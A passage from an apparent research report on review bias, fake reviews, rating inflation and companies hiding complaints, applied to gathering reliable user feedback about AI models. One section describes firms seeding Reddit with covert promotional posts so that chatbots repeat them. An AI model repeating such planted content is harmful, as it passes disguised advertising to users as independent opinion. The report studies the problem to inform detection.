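A taste for disagreement is compatible with the moderate ratings on Yelp, because where nearly everyone has given five stars, a three-star review is both moderate and a minority opinion. It is also compatible with the argument by Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers*, that experience in writing reviews leads people to avoid extreme ratings.

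### Losing interest before writing

Most explanations of under-reporting bias assume that people get less out of describing a moderate experience. In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) propose instead that many of these people never write a review because they forget or have more urgent things to do, and that this happens sooner when the experience was unremarkable.

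In their model, a customer who has not yet written a review writes one on any given day with probability r. If the customer doesn't, they drop out that day with probability φ (here a dropout rate, not the height of a curve). The probability that the customer ever writes a review is

**r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − φ))**

Suppose that everyone who still has a review in mind has the same 1% chance (r) of writing it each day, but that 5% of people with extreme experiences and 20% of people with moderate ones give up on the idea each day. About 17% of the first group and 5% of the second will eventually write a review, so extreme experiences produce three and a half times as many reviews per customer.

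A reminder to write a review should have different effects depending on why reviews are extreme. If people with moderate experiences have mostly dropped out, a reminder should bring them back and make the new reviews less extreme. If they never had much reason to write, or if extreme experiences are more common, the model predicts that a reminder will make the new reviews more extreme, as long as few people write on any given day.

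Brandes and colleagues tested this on a European travel site in the summer of 2017, using 189,842 hotel bookings. They randomly assigned customers to receive a first email reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip. They counted ratings of one, two, three and six on the site's six-point scale as extreme. On the first day, 55% of reviews from customers who had received the email were extreme, compared with 61% from those who had not. Both very good and very bad ratings became less common relative to moderate ones, so the average rating hardly changed in most comparisons.

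The result supports the idea that people drop out, but it doesn't show that this is the main reason they stay silent. The prediction assumes that the email only brings people back, but the email also contained a link to the review form. The link saved effort, which might have attracted people who had not thought the review worth their time. Even after the reminder, more than half of the reviews were extreme. Brandes and colleagues say that their experiment cannot rule out the other explanations.

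Earlier requests also produced more reviews. When the first email arrived one day after the trip, 20% of customers wrote a review, compared with 17% when it arrived after nine days.

### Asking and paying for reviews

A hotel group's records show more directly who stays silent. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had the private satisfaction ratings of 389,789 guests, whether or not they went on to post a public review. The group had randomly chosen about a quarter of these guests and, as soon as they finished its satisfaction survey, asked them to post their opinion on its website. The estimates in Karaman's statistical model imply these posting rates:

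| Private rating (out of 10) | Share who posted unprompted | Share who posted after a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 43% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Unprompted, the unhappiest hotel guests posted reviews 6.5 times as often as guests who gave a seven. After a request, they posted only 1.6 times as often. These figures estimate the ratio of reporting rates, which nobody can observe on a forum. However, everyone in the data belonged to the hotel group's loyalty programme and had already filled in the satisfaction survey, which only about 2% of invited guests do. They were unusually willing to give feedback, so the ratio among all guests could be quite different.

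The requests made the overall spread of ratings much more representative, but they did not correct the average. Karaman simulated a typical hotel where the average private rating was equivalent to 4.41 stars out of five. The average public rating was 4.51 if the hotel asked every guest for a review and 4.49 if it asked nobody. Both averages were too high by about the same amount because most guests were very satisfied, and very satisfied guests were over-represented in both cases.

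Karaman also found that guests adjust their ratings to what others have written. Unprompted reviewers had to visit a page that showed the hotel's average rating and recent reviews, while guests who responded to a request did not see that page first. Among guests who had privately given a two out of ten, 40% of the unprompted reviewers posted a higher rating in public, compared with 4% of those who responded to a request. This shift towards the average partly offset the excess of extreme opinions, which made the unprompted ratings more representative as a set but made individual reviews less accurate records of each guest's experience.

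Asking for reviews on one site may also affect complaints on another. The hotel group tested review requests for one week at randomly selected hotels before introducing them everywhere. Karaman compared 151 of these hotels with 2,140 others and estimated that the trial reduced one-star reviews on TripAdvisor, an independent travel site, by 48% over 120 days, with no detectable change in other ratings. Perhaps angry guests write only one review, and the hotel's request determines where they post it. The estimate is fragile because one-star reviews are so rare that the reduction amounts to about 20 reviews across all 151 hotels, and a single week of requests seems too little to halve four months of complaints.

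Between 2014 and 2016, Airbnb ran an experiment on listings that had no reviews yet. If a guest had not posted a review about eight or nine days after leaving, the company sent either an ordinary reminder or an offer of a $25 coupon for a review. Fradkin and Holtz (2021) report in *More Reviews May Not Help* that the offer raised the share of stays that led to a review by 53%, to 37%. The average rating fell, which suggests that less satisfied guests had been staying silent.

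The extra reviews did little good. Listings in the coupon group received more bookings for a while, but for shorter stays, so hosts earned no more. Later guests complained about as often as before. Fradkin and Holtz point out that most listings would soon have received a review anyway. The coupon brought the typical first review forward by only six days, and Airbnb did not display a star rating until a listing had three reviews. Extra feedback is worth less when other people will soon report the same thing. By that reasoning, paying for reports about an AI model would add little on common faults and more on rare ones.

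Incentives also seem to reduce bias in reviews of employers. Marinescu and colleagues found too many extreme reviews on the job site Glassdoor, according to Brandes and colleagues. Fradkin and Holtz list the study among several in which incentives or requests brought ratings closer to what people had experienced.

### From star ratings to forum posts

Purchasing bias works differently for a chatbot than for a CD. Many chatbots are free to try, so the expectation of disappointment keeps fewer people away. But users can leave at any time, and those who do probably stop visiting the forum too. The remaining members are likely to be heavy users who think the product is worth using despite its faults. To learn how its model behaves with users, a developer needs evidence from people who left, since a fault may be the reason they did, but not from people who never tried it.

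Forums also have no quick way to record satisfaction, such as a four-star rating, and someone whose chatbot worked as expected has little reason to start a thread on a help forum. Feedback on AI products may therefore lean negative, whereas shop reviews lean positive. The coding-assistant study described earlier is weak evidence for this, since extreme frustration was about seven times as common as extreme delight in users' messages. However, those messages were sent to the assistant rather than posted publicly, and programmers may be less likely to express delight to a machine.

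Studies of reviews differ on whether satisfied or dissatisfied customers post more. The unhappiest hotel guests were the most likely to post unprompted, whereas less satisfied Airbnb guests tended to stay silent. One possible reason is that Airbnb guests and hosts review each other, which gives guests a reason to be polite. Chatbot users have no such reason, but they may care what a forum's regulars think. If newcomers behave like the occasional posters in Möller-Herm and colleagues' experiments, they may withhold complaints in a community of enthusiasts and praise among angry threads. Two forums about the same model could therefore be biased in opposite directions.

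Surprise also affects whether people write reviews. Fradkin and Holtz cite research showing that whether buyers leave a review depends on how much the purchase changed their opinion of the seller. If the same is true of chatbot users, a new and surprising fault will attract more posts than its frequency warrants, and a familiar one will attract fewer.

Karaman's posting rates suggest how large these effects could be. Suppose 2% of an AI product's users have an experience as bad as a one-out-of-ten hotel stay and everyone else would give a seven. If they post unprompted at the same rates as hotel guests, 11.7% of posts will concern the bad experience. If the company asks everyone and they respond as the guests did, the figure is 3.2%, much closer to the true 2%. An AI developer's figures could easily be better or worse, because writing a forum post takes more effort than confirming a rating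 after a survey. Requests would also do little to reveal harms that users enjoy or fail to notice, since those users would say they were satisfied.

The advice to give frequent reviewers more weight does not transfer well to AI forums. On Yelp, frequent reviewers had mostly been to the same kinds of restaurants as everyone else. Someone who posts on an AI forum every day may be a professional programmer who uses the model in unusual ways and knows how to work around its common faults. Giving that person's posts more weight might reduce the share of extreme opinions, but it would make the results even less representative of beginners, children or people in distress. Frequent posters are more useful for detecting faults, since they seem less afraid to disagree with the majority and may report a fault that others doubt.

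If people with moderate experiences drop out quickly, minor faults will be the most likely to go unreported. Someone who spent ten minutes correcting a formula may have forgotten it by the evening, while someone whose coding assistant deleted a folder will remember it for weeks. A developer could recover some of the missing reports by asking users about problems at the end of a session. But the answers would normally go only to the developer, and if the TripAdvisor result holds up, some of the angriest users would not bother to post in public. Outsiders would see fewer complaints on independent forums even though the product had not improved and no moderator had deleted anything.

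## Fake and organised reviews: how researchers detect them

Some reviews come from people with a stake in the product, who may not have had the experience they describe. They include sellers praising their own goods, rivals criticising them, and people paid by either. Sterner reports estimates that 5% to 33% of reviews are fake, depending on the site and the detection method. Researchers usually have to infer who is behind a review, but accidents occasionally reveal it. In 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, who included some of the books' own authors and publishers.

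### Comparing an open site with a verified one

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore cost the price of a room and left a credit-card record.

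The hotels did look worse on TripAdvisor, where one- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's total, compared with 15% on Expedia. The two sites may attract different travellers, so this gap doesn't prove fraud. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap was wider for hotels that someone had a reason to attack. A hotel can gain from a fake bad review of the hotel next door, and small independent owners risk the least by posting one. A fake review helps only one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel with the same owner. When TripAdvisor found that an executive at one Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, it also removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

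The comparison subtracts twice:

**excess bad reviews = (open share − verified share, for hotels with a motivated neighbour) − (open share − verified share, for hotels with no neighbour)**

Subtracting within each bracket removes the hotel's real quality, which is the same on both sites. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes any general difference between the two sites' users.

After adjusting for features such as the hotel's age, class and location, Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had an excess of bad reviews of 4.7 percentage points, or about six extra bad reviews for a hotel with 120 reviews. By similar reasoning, they estimated that independent hotels with small owners had about seven more five-star reviews per 120 than chain hotels with large owners. Rivals therefore seemed to be posting fake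 bad reviews, and insiders fake good ones.

The evidence that hotels post fake criticism of their rivals is stronger than the evidence that they post fake praise for themselves. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, and the estimated effects on praise shrank by about half when the researchers adjusted for the hotels' other features. It is much harder to see why honest reviewers on TripAdvisor in particular would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

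This design can't measure fraud that is equally common everywhere. If every hotel had ten fake reviews on TripAdvisor, the second subtraction would remove them. It also can't identify which reviews are fake. Mayzlin and colleagues tried looking only at TripAdvisor accounts that had posted a single review, since creating a new account is the easiest way to fake one. Those accounts wrote 23% of the reviews and gave more extreme ratings than other users. But their ratings matched the hotels' motives for faking reviews less clearly than TripAdvisor ratings as a whole did. Many of the accounts probably belonged to honest guests who had had an unusual stay, and careful fakers may avoid new accounts.

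Expedia's booking requirement had a cost too. The average hotel had 42 reviews there and 120 on TripAdvisor.

### Using a site's own filter

Yelp's software filters out reviews that it classifies as suspicious. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated these filtered reviews, about 16% of restaurant reviews, as a stand-in for fakes and looked at which restaurants received them. Restaurants with weak reputations had more of them, and chains had fewer than independent restaurants. Restaurants that faced more competition were more likely to receive unfavourable filtered reviews. As with the hotels, this pattern suggests that both insiders and rivals write fake reviews.

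This evidence depends on the accuracy of Yelp's filter. The count misses fakes that get past the software and includes honest reviews that it filters out. The filter could also create the pattern itself. If it tends to remove reviews by inexperienced users, and such users write a larger share of the reviews of little-known restaurants, those restaurants will appear to commit more fraud. As a check, Luca and Zervas examined businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting operation soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

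### Watching sellers buy reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed sellers buying reviews rather than inferring that they did. Between October 2019 and June 2020, their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products for which sellers sought reviews. The groups averaged about 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then received a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid recruits an extra amount, averaging $6.24. Sellers encouraged long reviews with photos and usually asked recruits to wait ten days before posting.

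The recruits really bought the products, so Amazon labelled their reviews as verified purchases. The hotel researchers' method would therefore fail on Amazon, as He and colleagues point out. Looking for low ratings wouldn't have identified the sellers either, since their products averaged 4.4 stars when recruitment began, compared with 4.2 for competing products.

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, weekly reviews roughly doubled. New ratings rose by about 0.11 stars in the first two weeks but returned to their earlier level within two to four weeks. The share of one-star reviews climbed after recruitment ended. Two months later, it exceeded 20% among products that had been on Amazon for fewer than 60 days when recruitment began. He et al. conclude that the sellers were mostly hiding poor quality, though some of the angry reviewers may have been trying to bring an inflated average back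 down.

In this market, sellers bought fake reviews of their own products. The researchers' cost calculation suggests why. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the recruited reviewer about $27, including tax and the PayPal fee, and gets $23 back from Amazon. Including the cost of the product, the review costs the seller about $19. Each additional genuine sale earns $8, so the seller breaks even after 2.4 of them. A fake bad review of a rival's $25 product would cost the full $27, and any customers it drove away might go to some other competitor.

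The study could have missed sellers who recruited through more private channels. Almost none of the sellers it found were well-known brands, which may buy fewer reviews or may hide it better. The researchers also couldn't tell which of a product's reviews the seller had bought.

### How well detectors do now

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, which suggests it could recognise many of the fakes. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, and half took more than 53 days, by which time most sellers had finished recruiting. Nobody outside the Facebook groups knows how many of the deleted reviews were honest or how many fakes remained, so the 43% doesn't measure accuracy. Amazon probably relied heavily on account histories, because when it deleted an unusually large number of reviews in March 2020, the deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers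 rather than particular products.

Wording is a less reliable sign of a fake review. An earlier team paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that they described the layout less precisely than genuine guests did. Mayzlin and colleagues object that those writers had never visited the hotels, whereas a hotel's own employee would know the layout well. The signs can also differ between sites. Yelp's filter was less likely to set aside long reviews, but the reviews Amazon deleted were longer on average than the ones it kept.

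Since then, language models have made convincing text almost free to produce. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people distinguished machine-written product reviews from real ones with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as chance. Language models did no better and sometimes did worse. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to mistake fake negative reviews for real ones, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide whether a complaint is real.

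Suppose that 100 of a forum's 1,000 posts are fake and that a moderator judges each kind correctly 50.8% of the time. The moderator would remove 51 fake posts and 443 genuine ones. The share of posts that are fake would fall only from 10% to 9.7%, and the forum would lose nearly half of its genuine posts.

A site that can check purchases, payments and account histories should do much better than this, though how much better is unclear. The Amazon data also come from before machine-written text became easy to produce. Sterner expects fake reviews to increase unless detection improves as quickly as the tools for writing them. Sterner also warns that software trained to find fakes may flag honest but unusual reviews. The first report of a rare fault in an AI model is likely to be unusual, so aggressive filtering could remove the posts that a safety team most needs.

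### Posts written for chatbots to read

Companies now write fake posts for chatbots as well as for people, because chatbots draw on Reddit when they answer questions. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported on r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment with supplements and unapproved drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy had been secretly filling it with posts in the hope that chatbots would repeat them.

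The moderators responded by banning all new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The ban stops the advertising, but it also stops anyone from reporting a side effect there.

The report relies on the moderators' accounts and does not count the fake posts. But the motive they describe would apply equally to AI companies. Someone choosing a coding assistant may well ask a chatbot which is best, and the answer may draw on Reddit threads comparing them. A post could influence that answer even if hardly anyone had read it, so a thread's small audience is no longer a reason to assume it is honest.

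### Applying the designs to AI communities

Researchers could adapt the hotel design by comparing complaints about one model in an open forum with complaints in a forum limited to verified customers. Since every major model has competitors, there is no equivalent of a hotel without neighbours. The motive to attack might instead vary over time, for example by rising when a rival launches a product.

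Suppose that complaints make up 24% of posts in the open forum and 16% in the verified one during an ordinary month. In the month of a rival's launch, they rise to 30% and 18%. The gap has grown from 8 to 12 percentage points, so the excess is 4 points. These figures are invented, and real ones would be difficult to interpret for several reasons:

- Free users may get a weaker model or a lower usage limit than paying customers, so they may have more to complain about. If the developer tightened those limits in the month of the launch, honest complaints would widen the gap.
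- A launch gives honest users something to compare their own model with. People who can switch for nothing may be quicker to say that they are leaving.
- If the developer runs the verified forum, its moderators may remove complaints there, which would widen the gap just as fake complaints in the open forum would.
- The hotel study had thousands of hotels to compare. There are only a few leading AI developers, so one unusual month could easily produce a gap of this size.

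Verification also deters fake reviews less for an AI product than for a hotel. Each fake review on Expedia required a booking, but one month's chatbot subscription could allow any number of posts. The comparison would work better if the forum counted each paying account only once.

Watching recruitment, as He and colleagues did, is more promising because it doesn't depend on a comparison between forums. But it would work only if the recruiters advertised where researchers could find them, and it would miss a developer's employee who posts praise without mentioning the connection. US endorsement guidelines cover almost exactly this case. Mayzlin and colleagues quote an example in which an employee of a music player company promotes its product on a message board for enthusiasts and should disclose the job.

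Fake complaints distort the share of posts about a fault more than the same number of fake compliments. In the earlier example of the noisy fault, 200 of 1,180 posts (16.9%) were about the fault. Adding 100 fake compliments would lower the share to 15.6%, while adding 100 fake complaints about the fault would raise it to 23.4%. The harm that users rarely noticed produced only four posts, so 20 fake complaints about it would outnumber the real ones by five to one.

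### Fakes and sincere campaigns

Many similar complaints in one week may also come from users who have organised themselves. Suppose a fault affects 2,000 people and 10% of them post about it, producing 200 posts. The total would rise to 400 if a rival added 200 fake complaints, or if a user campaign persuaded another 10% of the affected people to post. The campaign raises the reporting rate among people who experienced the fault, whereas the fake posts add people who never did. A developer should discard the fakes but keep the campaign's posts, because each may contain details of a real failure. It should not conclude from the campaign's posts that the fault has become twice as common.

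The usual signs of fraud don't distinguish fake reviews from organised ones, because real campaigners may also create accounts just to take part, post on the same day and copy a suggested text. Machine-written prose is an especially poor sign of fraud on an AI forum, where many honest members probably ask a chatbot to draft their complaints.

Usage logs are more informative. If the developer can match forum accounts to product accounts, it can check whether the people complaining had used the model and whether their sessions contain the fault. In the example, the developer would find about 400 matching sessions after the campaign but only 200 after the rival's attack. Outsiders can't make this check, but they can look at how the posters were recruited. An organiser who openly asks people to describe their own experiences is running a campaign, while one who pays only for a particular opinion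 is buying fake reviews. Some cases will be mixed, since a rival's employees can join a campaign that real users started.

Engineers can also test the complaint itself. If they can reproduce the fault, it is real even if a competitor paid for the post. Failing to reproduce it proves less, because a model may respond differently to the same request.

Sincere campaigns about AI products certainly happen, and the best-known is the one to keep GPT-4o. The evidence described here on paid posting and attacks by rivals comes from hotels, restaurants, Amazon products and peptides, so it shows why and how people fake posts but not how often they do it on AI forums. AI companies have a reason to attack one another because their customers can often switch in minutes. But a scandal over fake posts could damage everything the largest companies sell, as it could for a hotel chain. Smaller companies, like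 independent hotels, have less to lose from such a scandal, as do resellers who earn a commission on subscriptions.

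## Feedback channels run by a company with a stake in the result

eBay has mixed interests in how its sellers look. It earns a fee on each sale, so it gains when shoppers trust sellers, but a shopper who has a bad experience may blame eBay and stop using the site. After a purchase, the buyer can leave a positive, neutral or negative rating, and nearly all ratings are positive. The median seller has a score of 100%, and even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%. These figures come from an eBay study by Nosko and Tadelis (2015), *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, which Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, cite.

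Such scores can arise without anyone deleting complaints. Nosko and Tadelis found that many dissatisfied buyers left no rating, and that buyers complained to eBay far more often than they rated a seller negatively.

### Counting silence on eBay

A seller's usual score is the number of positive ratings divided by the number of positive and negative ratings, so it ignores buyers who left none. Nosko and Tadelis proposed a different measure:

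**effective percent positive = positive ratings / all transactions**

Suppose two sellers each make 200 sales. The first receives 158 positive ratings and two negative ones, and the second receives 79 positive and one negative. Both have a usual score of 98.75%, but their effective percent positive is 79% and 39.5%, because 40 of the first seller's customers and 120 of the second's left no rating. Some people never rate anything, so a buyer who left no rating wasn't necessarily unhappy. But if the two sellers have similar customers, the difference in missing ratings suggests that the second is worse.

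Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure in a field experiment. For a randomly chosen group of shoppers, eBay's search results gave more prominence to sellers with a high effective percent positive. Those shoppers were more likely to buy on eBay again, so the silence contained information about quality that the usual score missed. The experiment used the measure only to rank search results. If eBay displayed it, sellers would have a reason to pester satisfied customers for ratings, and silence would become less informative.

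A company also can't raise its effective percent positive by deleting negative ratings, because the measure counts a deleted complaint the same as silence. However, calculating it requires knowing the number of transactions, and it works best when most satisfied people leave a rating. About two-thirds of eBay purchases get one. If only one AI user in a hundred posts on a forum, silence is normal whether the product is good or bad, and a small change in posting habits would affect the measure more than any change in quality.

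A developer could get better evidence from the rating buttons inside its product. Suppose users see a million answers a day and rate 0.6% of them, the share that programmers using Cider Chat rated. If half of these 6,000 ratings are positive, a drop from 3,000 to 2,800 positive ratings after an update would be hard to attribute to chance, even if negative ratings stayed at 3,000. The developer would still have to check that it had not moved the buttons or gained many new users that day.

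### Ratings that rise while satisfaction doesn't

Ratings can also become more favourable over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) shows that average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. On the site with the most detailed data, where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, the share of jobs that earned the maximum five stars grew from 33% to 85% in six years. The average rating there rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016.

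Ratings might have risen because freelancers improved. To test this, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote alongside their ratings. They trained a statistical model on comments from the site's early years to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later comments. If the comments had become warmer at the same pace as the stars rose, employers were probably happier, but if the stars had risen faster, employers were giving more stars for the same satisfaction.

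Suppose, for illustration, that the average rating rose from 3.9 to 4.8 stars, but the later comments would have earned only 4.2 by the early standard. Greater satisfaction would account for 0.3 of the 0.9-star increase, and lower standards for the other 0.6. In the real data, lower standards accounted for more than half of the increase. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The effect of lower standards could be larger than estimated, because the comments may also have become more polite.

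The site's private ratings also suggest that employers overstated their satisfaction in public. From April 2013, the site asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% of public ratings were three stars or lower. Among employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the freelancer four or more stars, almost as many as gave one star. Very few employers gave a positive answer in private and a negative rating in public.

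The site later switched to a private score from 0 to 10. Between June 2014 and early 2015, the average private score fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly. Someone who saw only the public ratings would have concluded that the service was getting better even though its customers were becoming less satisfied.

### Retaliation, pressure and kindness

Fear of retaliation is one reason people soften public ratings. Until 2008, eBay let sellers answer a negative rating by rating the buyer negatively. The freelancing site reduced this risk by hiding each party's rating until both had submitted one or until two weeks had passed, but a freelancer could still complain by email or refuse further work. Filippas and colleagues report that 20% of employers in a survey by the site said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive rating.

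Hiding ratings this way may not change much. When Airbnb began revealing guests' and hosts' reviews at the same time, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2% (Fradkin et al., cited in Filippas et al.).

A change on the freelancing site helps to show whether employers gave high scores out of fear or kindness. After collecting private scores for ten months, the site began showing employers each freelancer's average private score. It released the scores in batches so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which one. The private scores began rising immediately, while the tone of written comments hardly changed. If employers had only feared retaliation, the change should have made little difference. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. The rise is good evidence for kindness, though some employers may not have trusted the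 site to keep them anonymous.

In the researchers' model, ratings climb because the harm done by a rating depends on what everyone else receives, whereas kindness alone would only make them high. As ratings rise, a mildly critical one does more damage, so fewer people are willing to give it, and the average rises further. Four stars was above the freelancing site's average in early 2007, but 0.85 stars below it in May 2016. Newcomers may also learn to inflate ratings from other members. *Inflation in Reputation Systems* found that reviewers who had not yet settled into a platform's community were less likely to inflate theirs.

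The owner of a marketplace may have little reason to stop rating inflation. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* studied a platform that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood. The change inflated the ratings, and purchases and sellers' sales increased.

Kindness should inflate ratings of AI models less than ratings of freelancers, because a thumbs-down for a model doesn't put a freelancer's next job at risk. Filippas and colleagues suggest the same reason for the wider spread of ratings on Amazon and Yelp. But people who build a business on a developer's model depend on the developer for access, prices and technical help, and may hesitate to criticise it on a forum its staff read. Regular members may also hold back because they know the moderators. Nobody has measured how much either matters on an AI forum.

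Users' standards could instead rise. Someone who has used several generations of chatbots may give a thumbs-down to an answer that would have impressed them two years earlier. A developer comparing this year's ratings with an earlier model's therefore can't assume that a change in the average reflects a change in the product.

### When a company hides reviews of its own products

Fashion Nova, an online clothing retailer in California, used software that published four- and five-star reviews automatically and held lower ones for the company's approval. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, the company approved none of the lower ones from late 2015 until November 2019. Hundreds of thousands of reviews stayed hidden. The case was the FTC's first over a company's efforts to conceal negative reviews (FTC, 2022).

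Hiding reviews below four stars raises the average rating and makes bad products hard to tell from good ones. The table shows two invented products with 100 reviews each.

| | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star | True average | Average shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product | 60 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4.10 | 4.80 |
| Poor product | 30 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 3.05 | 4.67 |

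The difference between the products' ratings shrinks from more than a star to 0.13 stars. The number of visible reviews is more revealing, at 75 for the good product and 45 for the poor one, but shoppers can interpret it only if they know how many people bought each product.

Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle the allegations, so no court ruled on them. It also had to publish all reviews of the products it was still selling, except for obscene, sexually explicit, racist, unlawful or irrelevant ones. Complaints about shipping and returns count as relevant. In January 2025, the FTC sent customers nearly $2.4 million (FTC, 2025).

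Software put the complaints in a queue and the company left them there, so nobody had to read a complaint and decide to delete it. An AI forum that holds certain posts for approval could lose reports the same way if nobody cleared the queue, whether or not anyone intended to hide them.

Besides Fashion Nova, the FTC investigated Yotpo, a company that manages reviews for online shops, and found that more than 4,500 of Yotpo's clients were automatically publishing only four- and five-star reviews. The agency used this finding to justify a national rule and explained its reasoning in the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024).

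### The American rule on reviews

The rule, in force since October 2024, bans buying and selling fake reviews. It also bans businesses from suppressing negative reviews through intimidation, threats of violence or baseless lawsuits, or certain false public accusations.

Under its provision on hidden reviews, a business may not falsely state or imply that the reviews it displays are most or all of those it received when it has excluded some for low ratings or negative sentiment. The provision does not ban the deletion itself. The agency's original proposal listed acceptable reasons for withholding a review, including abuse, personal information, trade secrets and a reasonable belief that the review is fake, and required businesses to apply them equally to favourable and unfavourable reviews.

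Under a separate provision, a business may not materially misrepresent that a review site it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. This could apply to an AI developer that secretly ran an "independent" ranking of chatbots. But the provision, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024), excludes consumer reviews. The FTC added this exclusion after retailers and others objected that the draft could outlaw ordinary customer reviews on a shop's own website.

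The provision on hidden reviews can apply to a developer's discussion forum only if posts there count as consumer reviews. The rule's text on CustomsMobile defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, service or business, published on a site "dedicated in whole or in part to receiving and displaying such evaluations". A post complaining that a new model is worse at French is an evaluation, and a forum with a feedback category might be partly dedicated to evaluations. A request for help with an error message probably isn't an evaluation. FTC staff, in their answers to businesses, treat unpaid customers' replies in a shop's question-and-answer section as outside the rule, which suggests that much of a help forum would be outside it too.

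The developer would also have to remove posts because they were negative. A rule that sends all discussion of ChatGPT to another site applies to praise as well as complaints, at least on paper. Finally, the developer would have to give the impression that the remaining posts were most or all of those it had received. This is harder to argue for OpenAI, which openly reserves the right to remove forum posts at will. But a disclaimer may not be enough. In discussing company-controlled sites, the FTC wrote that a disclosure can't cure an express false claim, and that whether it can cure an implied one depends on the overall impression.

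An ordinary help forum therefore probably falls outside the provision. A developer would be at greater risk if it advertised a page as showing what its users think and then deleted the criticism, or if it hid low star ratings in a shop for chatbot add-ons. The FTC Act's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices might apply where the rule doesn't. It might also cover a company that asks only satisfied customers for reviews, which FTC staff say the rule doesn't specifically prohibit.

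Even if read broadly, the rule would do little to help a safety team. It protects shoppers from being misled, and a company can avoid misleading them by publishing no feedback at all. These provisions do not require a developer to keep a report of dangerous behaviour or pass it to an engineer.

Enforcement has concentrated on fake praise. On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) included the ban on presenting filtered reviews as a complete set. But *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm KJK, singled out paying employees to solicit five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

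In April 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, a seller of supplements for children's growth. The agency alleged that employees and vendors wrote reviews and that customers received free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The following month, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service over allegedly fake reviews of a home repair business that employed no technicians (Inside Privacy, *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule with Complaint Against*, 2026). Neither case tested the provision on hidden reviews or its application to a forum.

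### Apple's forum and Tesla's testers

In July 2010, the American product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports* announced that it couldn't recommend Apple's iPhone 4, because a finger over a gap in the phone's metal edge could weaken the signal. Technology news sites reported that Apple had removed threads about the magazine's findings from its support forum. The motive is uncertain. The forum was for technical help, so moderators may have considered a magazine's verdict off-topic, but a customer with poor reception would have found the information useful.

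The removals did little to hide the problem, since the magazine had its own readers and the press covered the story widely. Within days, Apple offered buyers free cases that covered the gap. It also argued that the problem was small, because only 0.55% of buyers had called its support line about reception. That figure is the share of buyers affected multiplied by the share of affected buyers who called, so Apple couldn't derive the size of the problem from its support calls, even with a complete record of them. If half of the affected buyers called, 1.1% of buyers had the problem, but if one in twenty called, 11% had it.

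A company can also discourage users from writing complaints. Tesla asked customers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads to accept confidentiality terms that reportedly discouraged them from sharing anything that showed the software in a bad light. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies partly on drivers' reports to find defects. In October 2021, it wrote to Tesla that terms which might discourage testers from reporting safety concerns to NHTSA were unacceptable, and that even limits on public posts could deprive the agency of safety information.

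In the language of the earlier model, Apple's moderators lowered the survival rate of posts, while Tesla's terms could lower the reporting rate. An outsider can sometimes detect a deleted thread from an old link or a saved copy, but has no such evidence of a post that a tester decided not to write. A developer that gives selected users early access to a model under terms like Tesla's could have a forum with no deletions and very little criticism.

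Both episodes involved safety or a defect, but nobody outside Apple knows what share of antenna threads it removed, and NHTSA's letter doesn't show how many testers kept quiet.

### Reasons to keep a channel honest

Owners also remove posts that would mislead readers. Review platforms take down millions of fake reviews every year, according to Consumer Reports (2023), which still considers the number left online staggering. Often only the owner can see the payments and account histories that help identify fakes. A forum that removed nothing would be a poor source of safety information, because genuine reports would be hard to find among the spam and abuse.

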